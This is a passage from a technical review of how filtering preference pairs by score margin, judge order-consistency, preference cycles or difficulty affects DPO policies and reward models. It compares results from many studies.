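A pair with a score margin of 5 and an implicit margin of 5 would rank near the top under Deng and colleagues' method but have an alignment potential of 0 under Huang and colleagues' method. Deng and colleagues take the implicit margin from a small, briefly trained model as a second opinion on the label, while Huang and colleagues take it from the student to see what it already knows. The results for implicit margins alone don't show which use is better, because pairs with large implicit margins trained a better policy than pairs with near-zero ones on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback,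 but a worse one on TL;DR.

### The largest margin is not the best one

Developers who have several answers to each prompt can set the margin by choosing which two to pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they found the answers closest to seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) on either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points, which produced 84 policies.

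The best pairing was usually $\mu+2\sigma$ as the chosen answer and $\mu-2\sigma$ as the rejected one. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Pairing the same chosen answer with a rejected answer at $\mu+\sigma$ gave 34.63%. Every dataset had one pair per prompt, so the number of pairs, the prompts and the chosen answers can't explain the 13.5-point difference. This is some of the best evidence that near ties make poor training pairs for DPO, although even the weakest pairing did not leave a policy worse than its starting checkpoint.

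Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as is common practice, did about 3 points worse than the best pairing. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 200 are about 5.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 for the best pairing. The extreme pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be so bad that a policy learns little by avoiding it. That would also explain why sampling more answers did not help under the common practice. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate fell as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200.

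Their remedy is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer, however many samples there are. Win rates then rose with the total number of samples, up to a point.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, offer another reason why a large margin can mislead. Two very different answers differ in length, tone and format as well as in quality, and the policy may learn any of these differences. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the score margin by how different the answers are overall:

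$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator is half the confidence weight $C$ from earlier. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For a pair with a margin of 1, an edit distance of 50 and a log-probability difference of 20, the measure is 0.231 / 71, or 0.0033. For a pair with a margin of 3, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100, it is 0.453 / 501, or 0.0009. The first pair ranks higher despite its smaller margin because quality accounts for more of the difference between its answers.

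Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal tested, the average value of this measure correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the score margin alone. They then used the measure to choose new pairs from existing pools of answers. In four of these tests, the original pairs were the best and worst of five answers from one model. The new pairs had an average margin 11 to 16% lower, but the length-controlled win rate rose in all four, by 0.05 to 2.3 points.

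The margin still mattered most. When Huang and Goyal left it out and chose the most similar answers, Llama-2-7B's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8. When they kept the margin but left out the edit distance, the win rate rose to 24.0 but the result on another benchmark fell, so it is unclear how best to measure the difference between answers.

### A threshold that hardly mattered

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives the clearest example of a margin threshold that had little effect. It studies direct Nash optimization, which aims for a policy that no rival would beat more than half the time. In practice, the method runs repeated rounds of DPO on pairs drawn from the policy's and GPT-4o's answers, filtered by the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two answers.

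The exact method trains the policy to match the probability that one answer is better, while the DPO loss treats that probability as 1. This approximation is reasonable if the true probability is 0.95 and poor if it is 0.55. The filter keeps only pairs with large score gaps, which should make the approximation more accurate, although a gap on a rubric from 0 to 6 is not a calibrated probability.

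The table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the minimum gap rose. Before training, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 31.7%.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4 |
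| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1 |

The number of pairs fell by almost 99%, but the win rates stayed within 2.4 points. Each win rate comes from a single run, and the differences are small enough to be noise. The training pipeline and learning rate mattered more. A run with the same minimum gap of 2 in a different pipeline scored 43.9, and two learning rates gave results 5 to 10 points apart.

The sweep did not include near ties. Even with a minimum gap of 1, chosen answers scored about 2 points more than rejected ones on average. All five runs therefore trained on clear preferences and differed in how clear they were, so the flat result is compatible with the poor performance of near ties in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

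It is also unclear why 1,815 pairs were enough. Each pair with a gap of 5 may improve the policy much more than other pairs do, or the policy may need only a few updates to get most of the available gain. At 32 pairs per update, 1,815 pairs fill about 57 batches, not counting pairs reused from earlier rounds. Training on a random 1,815 of the 148,764 pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

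The study had no run without a filter. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the 2024 paper that introduced direct Nash optimization, by Rosset and colleagues, compared large-margin filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped. The comparison used a single 7B base model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

### Pairs that are too hard for the student

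A correctly labeled pair may still be a poor training example if the student model can't yet detect the difference that decided the label. Suppose the rejected answer is a long proof with one subtle mistake. A small model that can't detect the mistake may learn to avoid something else, such as long proofs. The same pair can train a more capable model to avoid such mistakes.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested this idea by measuring difficulty with models of the same kind as the student. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this for three different splits and averaged the losses. Because the DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, dropping the hardest pairs keeps those with large positive implicit margins, much as Deng and colleagues do.

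Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave Mistral-7B a length-controlled win rate of 27.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 15.1 for standard DPO on the full dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 24.9 and 18.2. Gao and colleagues took the standard DPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may explain some of the gain. In their own runs with four student models, including the difficult pairs also lowered the win rate, by 9.4% overall.

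They argue that the difficult pairs were not simply mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in another dataset, performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This rules out the possibility that most labels were backwards. But if about half were wrong, reversing them all would still leave about half wrong, and performance would drop either way. The test therefore can't distinguish pairs that are too hard from pairs with nearly random labels.

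Comparing students of different sizes provides better evidence. Gao and colleagues ranked about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard and found that training worked best on the easiest 64% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% for one with 14 billion. The larger model could thus use pairs that made the smaller one worse. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a curve fitted to ten runs per model.

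Training a 7B student on pairs ranked by 3B models also helped, though slightly less than using rankings from 7B models. A smaller model can therefore estimate difficulty reasonably well, at least when the student is only about twice its size.

A judge's uncertainty about a pair doesn't necessarily measure how difficult the pair is for the student. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels already existed, so a pair that was difficult for the 3B model could still have a good label. When a weak judge labels the pairs itself, the labels it is uncertain about are also more likely to be wrong. A stronger student could use more of the difficult pairs, but only if their labels are accurate. Keeping 81% of the data instead of 64% might therefore add useful examples, wrong labels or both.

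### What else changes when pairs are dropped?

A filtered dataset is smaller, so the policy usually gets fewer updates. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, fewer updates alone improved results on TL;DR but worsened them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where training on a random 10% of the data always did worse than training on the full dataset.

In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of selection from the effect of data volume more carefully. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with five random seeds, both with the original labels and after corrupting some of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained model ordered held-out pairs correctly.

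| Pairs dropped | Original labels | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 50.1 | 43.0 |
| Random 10% | 54.2 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| 10% chosen by implicit margin | 56.5 | 54.4 | 48.6 |

Dropping pairs at random made almost no difference to accuracy on held-out pairs, while dropping them by implicit margin added 2.6 to 5.6 points. The benefit grew with the number of bad pairs. This accuracy measures how well a policy tells good answers from bad ones, but a policy that does this well may not write good answers. Jia and colleagues improved on the implicit margin by dropping pairs whose gradients pointed against those of the rest of the batch, reaching 52.0 with 40% corruption.

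Filtering for large margins may also improve the policy partly by selecting better chosen answers for it to imitate, and not only by selecting clearer preferences. Xiao and colleagues found that raising the chosen answer's score improved the policy when the rejected answer stayed at $\mu-2\sigma$. In the direct Nash optimization study, every chosen answer had to score at least 5 out of 6, so raising the minimum margin mostly changed the rejected answers, and the win rate barely changed. In separate runs, removing GPT-4o's own answers from the candidates lowered performance by 6.9 points.

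Filtering by margin also changes the mix of prompts. Deng and colleagues report that low-margin pairs usually come with low-quality prompts, so a margin filter partly selects for better prompts. In other datasets, it may select for easier prompts, because a simple factual question can produce one plainly right answer and one plainly wrong one. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same prompts for every pairing. A developer filtering an existing dataset could compare the pairs it keeps to a random subset with the same mix of prompts.

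Finally, almost all these win rates come from AI judges, which may favour longer answers or answers like their own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter tends to produce longer answers, and correcting for length shrinks Mistral-7B's gain from 16.4 points to 12.0. In the direct Nash optimization study, GPT-4o rated the training answers, judged the final policies and wrote the answers they were compared with. When Llama-3.1-70B rated the training answers instead, the total gain from training fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. Llama's ratings may have been less accurate, or GPT-4o may have favoured the policy trained on its own preferences. In the second case, keeping only the pairs with the largest GPT-4o margins could raise the measured win rate without making the answers better for people.

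## What happens when pairs judged differently in different orders are dropped?

In one experiment below, training on the judge's most consistent rankings produced a better policy than training on a random selection of the same size. No other experiment below made that comparison, and the judge in this one was much stronger than the student. Much of the benefit may come from removing close pairs, where the order of the answers tends to decide the verdict. A judge that prefers short answers will prefer them in either order, so the errors this causes stay in the data.

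### How often the order decides the verdict

In 2023, Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries to three sizes of PaLM 2 in both orders. On 18% of pairs, the largest model chose the same position both times, and so chose a different summary each time. The middle model did so on 21% of pairs and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest model chose the summary shown first 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models chose the one shown second 91% and 99% of the time.

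Newer judges still change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges, from small open models to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on answers in seven languages. The verdict stayed the same after the swap in 64.8% of comparisons. In 15.0%, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 4.2% they chose whichever came second. They could also declare a tie, so most of the remaining 16% were presumably wins in one order and ties in the other.

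*Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead reports how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can have a small gap and still flip often, because pairs where it picks the first answer in both orders cancel pairs where it picks the second in both. If every pair appears in both orders and there are no ties, the gap is half the difference between the rates of these two kinds of flip. Under those conditions, at least 38% of Qwen's verdicts flip, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could have almost any flip rate.

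Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.008 on this measure. But in *WARP* (2026), a study of retrieval systems for public opinion, the same model judged 46% of comparisons to be ties when every order-dependent verdict was counted as a tie. Some of those may have been real ties, and the tasks differed. Still, a developer who plans to drop flipped pairs should measure the flip rate directly.

### Why close pairs flip most

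*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. If the answers are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Delhi", most judges will put Paris first and Delhi last. If all three say Paris in slightly different words, they are almost equally good, and something irrelevant can decide the ranking.

Like the worked example earlier, *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's preference for answer A, $\theta$, from the advantage of coming first, $\beta$. In its model, the log-odds for A are $2\theta + 2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when it comes second. Dropping pairs judged differently in different orders therefore acts as a margin filter, with the judge's position bias as the threshold.

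They estimated $\beta$ for three judges on summaries of news articles. The last column below converts each estimate into a probability, $\sigma(2|\beta|)$, ignoring ties.

| Judge | Estimated $\beta$ | Verdict flips if the judge's preference, without position bias, is below |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

The negative values mean that all three favoured the second position. With DeepSeek as the judge, the filter would remove only near ties, whereas with Claude Haiku 4.5 it would keep only the most one-sided pairs.

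These thresholds are rough because Zhang and colleagues inferred them from verdicts rather than the judges' probabilities. They also may not transfer to other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in *Reliability without Validity*, although opposite flips could again be cancelling each other out. The judges in the summary experiment had to reply with a single letter, which may have made them more dependent on position.

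The model also assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When two answers were identical plain text, the judges it tested declared a tie every time, in both orders. Position bias appeared when one answer displayed something that looked like a citation. If the bias varies from pair to pair, some clear preferences will flip and some near ties will not. That could help explain why small margins predicted flips so poorly in the tests by Shaik and colleagues described earlier.

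### Ranking the same answers five times

Devine tested how the consistency of a judge's rankings affects training. Seven language models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. Before each ranking, GPT-4 wrote a short comment on each answer. The order of the comments changed too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of answer order.

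GPT-4's rankings were unstable but far from random. Only 8.4% of top-ranked answers came top all five times, and only 20.2% of bottom-ranked answers came last all five times. This is a strict test, since even an answer with a 61% chance of coming top in each round would come top in all five only 8.4% of the time.

To score each prompt for consistency, Devine used Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It starts from the sum of each answer's five ranks. If the rankings agree perfectly, the seven totals are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35. If they are unrelated, every total is close to 20. Without ties,

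$$W = \frac{1}{700}\sum_{i=1}^{7}(R_i - 20)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the total for answer $i$, and 700 is the largest value the sum can take. W is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when all the totals are equal. It covers the whole ranking, although training uses only the best and worst answers, so a prompt can score poorly because the middle answers keep changing places.

The student was an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model based on Llama 3. Devine trained it with ORPO, a method related to DPO that combines learning from pairs with imitating the chosen answers. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10, assigned by GPT-4 Turbo.

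| Language | Before training | All prompts | Most consistent 75% | Most consistent 50% | Most consistent 25% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.11 | 7.65 | 7.77 | 7.74 | 7.44 | 7.41 |
| English | 7.73 | 7.98 | 7.94 | 7.98 | 8.22 | 7.72 |
| French | 7.66 | 7.84 | 7.46 | 7.78 | 7.81 | 7.51 |
| German | 7.26 | 7.28 | 7.64 | 7.70 | 7.71 | 7.03 |
| Japanese | 6.56 | 7.20 | 7.12 | 7.34 | 7.04 | 6.82 |
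| Russian | 8.19 | 8.30 | 8.74 | 8.94 | 8.81 | 8.32 |
| Mean | 7.42 | 7.71 | 7.78 | 7.91 | 7.84 | 7.47 |

Training on the most consistent half of the pairs matched or beat training on all of them in five of the six languages. The average gain was 0.20 points, mostly from German and Russian. The Russian scores exclude mathematics, coding and reasoning.

The random half is the more informative comparison, and Afzali and colleagues' filter experiments lacked this control. The consistent half beat the random half in every language, by 0.44 points on average. The random half did worse than the full dataset, so having less data hurt here, but choosing consistent prompts more than made up for it.

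The size of the benefit is uncertain because the published scores come from one trained model per subset. Results on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that needs no AI grader, suggest that the models varied for reasons other than consistency. The student averaged 66.4% before training and 53.5% after training on all prompts. After training on the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25% of prompts, it averaged 66.2%, 60.2% and 66.9% respectively. All three filtered subsets led to higher scores than the full set, but the 50% subset, which did best on MT-Bench, was at least 6 points below the other two on Belebele.

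Filtering also changed the mix of languages. The most consistent quarter included 16 of the 97 English prompts but 39 of the 86 Vietnamese ones. This may be because all seven models write good English, which makes their English answers harder to separate. If so, filtering by consistency selects for clear pairs, as a margin filter does.

GPT-4 was far more capable than the student, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a weak judge. GPT-4 had also written one of the seven answers to each prompt, and its answers ranked highest on average. A closely related model then graded the students. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from the students matching GPT-4's preferences more closely.

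### Dropping or averaging?

Even the full dataset in that experiment used repeated judging. For each prompt, Devine combined the five rankings and took the answers with the best and worst totals as the chosen and rejected answers. The experiment therefore compared averaging alone with averaging followed by dropping. Filtering might look better against ranking each set of answers only once, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

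Lee and colleagues dropped nothing and trained a reward model on the averaged probabilities described earlier.

In their experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, its verdict changed with the order on 56% of pairs, and it matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time. Yet people preferred summaries from a policy trained on its averaged labels over the starting model's 68% of the time. With the largest PaLM 2 as the judge, the figure was 71%. Corrected for length, both figures were 59%. The smallest judge was the same size as the policy, so this result is closer to the weak-judge case than Devine's experiment is.

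An order-consistency filter would have dropped more than half of the small judge's labels. Training on the remaining labels might have produced an even better policy, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. A fair test would train one policy on all the averaged labels, another on only the consistent pairs, and a third on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

In the model Zhang and colleagues use, averaging log-odds would cancel the position bias exactly. Averaging probabilities gives a less confident result. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.20 in the other, the mean probability is 0.60, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.83.

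Averaging helps less when the judge returns only a verdict, because a flipped pair then has one vote for each answer and nothing to show which preference was stronger. Dropping the pair removes it from the reward model's training, while labelling it 0.5 trains the model to give both answers the same score. That score is right if the answers are equally good, but misleading if the judge missed an important difference. Both methods require two judgments per pair, so dropping doesn't reduce the labelling cost.

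### Contradictions among three or more answers

A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders on every pair can still contradict itself across pairs. For example, it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking fits all three verdicts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, call this a preference cycle. They found cycles in 5.0% of sets of four RewardBench 2 answers when GPT-5.2 was the judge and in 8.2% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was. Random verdicts on the six pairs in each set would produce cycles in 62.5% of sets.

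The method removes cycles by finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, then dropping the verdicts that contradict it. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B tie with two wins each, and C and D tie with one each. Every cycle includes D's win over A, so dropping that verdict leaves a clear ranking of A, B, C, D. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which gives 2, 1, −1 and −2.

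An exact search for the best ranking becomes slow as the number of answers grows, so Liu and colleagues use a faster approximation. It puts unbeaten answers at the front and winless ones at the back, then repeatedly picks the remaining answer with the best record. Unlike Devine's filter, this method drops individual verdicts and keeps every prompt.

They used the resulting rewards to train Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on 1,000 prompts, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran each method five times. The table shows average scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which Qwen3-14B scored 49.1 before training.

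| Treatment of contradictory verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 51.6 |
| Remove verdicts at random | 51.6 |
| Reverse the suspect verdicts | 51.0 |
| Remove the suspect verdicts | 52.9 |

Removing the suspect verdicts raised the score by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error of the gain. Random removal gained nothing, so the choice of verdicts seems to matter. In a separate comparison of four judge prompts, removing cycles added 0.8 to 1.7 points with every prompt. With Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, the gain on Arena-Hard was only 0.6 points, and the score on a writing benchmark barely changed. Overall, removing cycles seems to help slightly.

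The method depends on the judge's errors being independent of one another. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers per prompt, 85% of the removed verdicts were wrong, compared with about 20% of all verdicts. But the simulated judge made each mistake independently, and the answers always had a true ranking. People's preferences can form real cycles when one answer is more accurate, another more creative and a third easier to read, and the method would then remove valid verdicts.

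Having few cycles also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Of the four judge prompts, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, which cannot be part of a cycle.

### Consistent but wrong

Swapping two answers changes their positions but not their length, style or content. If a judge is biased towards short answers, the bias favours the same answer in both orders, which makes the verdict more likely to stay the same. A judge that always preferred the shorter answer would pass every order check and never produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Dropping pairs with inconsistent verdicts can therefore increase the share of remaining labels that reflect such a bias.

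Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write Chinese essays that sound less like AI. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared 382 pairs of essays in both orders and gave the same verdict both times on 307. Qian used 240 of those pairs for training and held out the other 67. Every DPO run used only pairs with agreeing verdicts, so the experiment cannot show whether dropping the other 75 helped.

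The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs it judged the same way in both orders. A first training run on 89 pairs reduced the median essay length from 237 characters to 151, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge preferred the trained model to the starting model in 18 of 24 comparisons and preferred the starting model in two. A longer run on all 240 pairs reduced the median to 75 characters, and Qian rejected that model.

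Using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters did not solve the problem, and the median was still 121. Adding a loss term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answers probable worked better. It brought the median back to 156, with a win rate of 77%.

By contrast, ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more often than people did. Many also favoured answers from their own model family, and judging each pair in both orders would not remove that preference.

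Factual mistakes can also remain after averaging. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT score answers in both orders and averaged the scores. Human checkers agreed with 78% of the resulting labels on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT tended to reward detail and an appealing style even when the final answer was wrong.

After training on these labels, the policy's answers won more comparisons against other answers, but the share that people found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about 11 answers on a test of 240 prompts. Li and colleagues then checked final answers against known solutions before labelling the pairs. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and the new policy's satisfaction rate was 2.1 points above the starting model's. That run also included about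 1,000 extra pairs on harmful prompts, so better labels may not account for the whole improvement.

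## Does filtering make a reward model more accurate?

Reward models trained on human labels filtered by margin have trained better policies, although in the main experiment they ordered test pairs correctly about as often as without filtering. There is less evidence for AI labels. One small reward model trained on its own confident labels improved overall but got worse at close comparisons. Close comparisons matter more as the policy improves, because fewer pairs of its answers differ clearly in quality.

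### The error in a single label

Most preference datasets have one label per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from what a single label leaves out. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. An ideal loss would give 60% of its weight to "A is better" and 40% to "B is better", but a single label for A puts all the weight on A. They derive the mean squared error between the actual and the ideal loss:

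$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (1-\bar p)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer, $\bar p$ is its average over the dataset, and $m$ is the reward model's score margin. The bracketed term is small when $p$ is high and similar for all pairs. If $p$ is 0.9 for every pair, the term is 0.01. If $p$ is 0.8 for half the pairs and 1 for the other half, the average is the same but the term is 0.02. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with a high and consistent preference difference.

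The derivation is weak because it treats $p$ and $m$ as independent, although the Bradley–Terry model makes $p$ a function of the margin. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the error for a single pair is $m^2(1-\sigma(m))^2$, which is zero for an exact tie and largest at a margin of about 1.3. The conclusion is better supported for gradients, which determine how the model changes. The gap between the actual and the ideal gradient is proportional to $1-p$, so it is largest for ties.

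The argument also assumes that the label always goes to the answer most people prefer. A human label is closer to a random draw. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, about 40% of the labels for such pairs favor B, and these errors act as noise that averages out over many pairs. An AI judge that gives A a probability of 0.6 picks A for every such pair. The argument therefore fits hard labels from an AI judge better than the human labels Lin and colleagues tested it on.

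### Filtering human labels

Their filter starts with a reward model trained on all the pairs, which here are human-labelled and come from HH-RLHF. They ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the model's two scores, kept between 40 and 90% of them, and trained a new reward model on those. They then used the new reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers to 512 test prompts with the answers people had chosen. The table shows the policies' win rates, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

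| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

Filtering beat the full dataset by 5 to 11 points. This comparison favors filtering, because its result is the best of several subsets, chosen on the same test prompts. The random subsets were selected the same way, and filtering still beat them by 6 to 9 points. Results generally declined when the filter kept less than about half the data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit for policies trained directly on pairs, where dropping the 90% with the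 smallest margins sharply lowered performance.

Filtering hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels. It did raise what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average of $\sigma(m)$ over the test pairs. This is the accuracy implied by the model's own margins, and doubling every margin usually raises it without changing any ranking. When they reversed the filter and kept the pairs with the smallest differences, accuracy on the human labels fell below 50%.

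The policies may have improved because the filtered reward models' scores had wider margins, which has the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Rescaling the full-data model's scores to match would test this. Alternatively, the filtered reward models may have been more accurate, but the test labels were too noisy to show it. In HH-RLHF, the crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

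### Weak, middling and strong preferences

In a 2024 experiment on which human-labeled pairs a reward model learns from, Wang and colleagues ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF by the average margin from ten reward models, described earlier. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

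Wang and colleagues split the data into 20 groups to study the margins. They then split it into tenths and trained a reward model from scratch on each.

| Training pairs | Average margin | Accuracy of the new reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest two tenths | Negative | Worse than guessing |
| Next two tenths | Near zero | About 50% |
| Remaining six tenths | Positive | Well above guessing, but not best for the strongest tenth |

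The weakest pairs did harm because most of their labels were backwards. When GPT-4 relabelled held-out pairs, it agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the weakest 500, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 95.6% of the strongest 500.

The strongest tenth had the most reliable labels but did not produce the best model. The model trained on it had a training loss that fell quickly towards zero while its validation loss rose, a standard sign of overfitting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface patterns. In their example about a singer's home address, the good answer begins with "No" and the bad one with "Yes", so the first word is enough to tell them apart. Once shortcuts like this separate most pairs, the loss and its gradients nearly vanish, and the model learns little about what makes one of two sensible answers better.

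These results apply only partly to an AI judge that filters its own labels, whose margins are never negative. But they point to a weakness in Lin and colleagues' filter, which uses the absolute difference and so keeps pairs with large negative margins. Wang and colleagues found those pairs the most harmful, so dropping them as well might have improved the filter's results.

The choice of test labels also affects which reward model looks best. When Wang and colleagues tested on the original human labels, their ordinary reward model beat versions trained on corrected or softened labels. On the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the human labels, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated and the versions trained on corrected labels did better overall.

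Emphasising clear pairs does not have to hurt close comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected several human judgments per pair and dropped pairs with near-zero averages or wide disagreement. They did not train on the discarded pairs, so the effect of dropping them is unknown. They also multiplied each remaining pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether people found the chosen answer slightly better, better or much better. With this weighting, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 83.5% on Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench that they describe as comparing good answers with great ones. With a different starting model, it rose from 82.9 to 85.7%. Each gain is less than two standard errors of a single score on 456 pairs, but accuracy rose with both models. The weighting may have worked because the slight preferences stayed in the data.

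### Training on AI labels

A reward model can label its own training data. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model label pairs, kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 0.8, and trained the model on them. They repeated this three times. Two of the models were first trained on a small set of labelled pairs, while PairRM was already a reward model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after self-training.

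| Reward model | Average, before | Average, after | Chat-Hard, before | Chat-Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM (0.4B) | 58.0 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 43.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 52.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 84.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |

Average accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points for all three models, but only the largest improved on Chat-Hard. He and colleagues suggest that the ordinary chat pairs favour long answers and the hard ones simple answers, and that small models struggle to learn both. The confidence threshold may not be the cause, at least for Gemma, which scored only 37.5 on Chat-Hard after training on all the datasets' own labels. He and colleagues did not test training on every self-generated label, because they assumed it would change nothing, so the gains could come partly from the extra data.

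In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared easy and hard pairs more directly, using the same number of each. To make easy pairs, they prompted a model to write one good answer and one bad one, so no judge was needed. For hard pairs, they took two ordinary answers from the same model and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model choose between them. A third method trained on easy pairs first, then intermediate ones, then hard ones. The table gives averages over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. Accuracy is agreement with human labels, and win rates come from GPT-4o comparing each policy with its starting model.

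| Training pairs | Gemma-2B, accuracy | Gemma-2B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Llama-3-8B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 66.7 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 84.7 |
| Hard only | 66.3 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 87.7 |
| Easy, then harder | 73.0 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 93.3 |

Easy pairs did about as well as hard ones for the smaller model but worse for the larger one. This fits the earlier finding that larger students can use more of the difficult pairs. Combining the two kinds was much better, but only when training went from easy to hard. The policies averaged 84.0 and 86.0 when the same stages were shuffled, and 79.3 and 81.0 when the hardest pairs came first. Hard pairs seem to be useful once the model has learned the obvious distinctions. However, the easy and hard pairs contained different answers, so this does not test filtering a fixed dataset.

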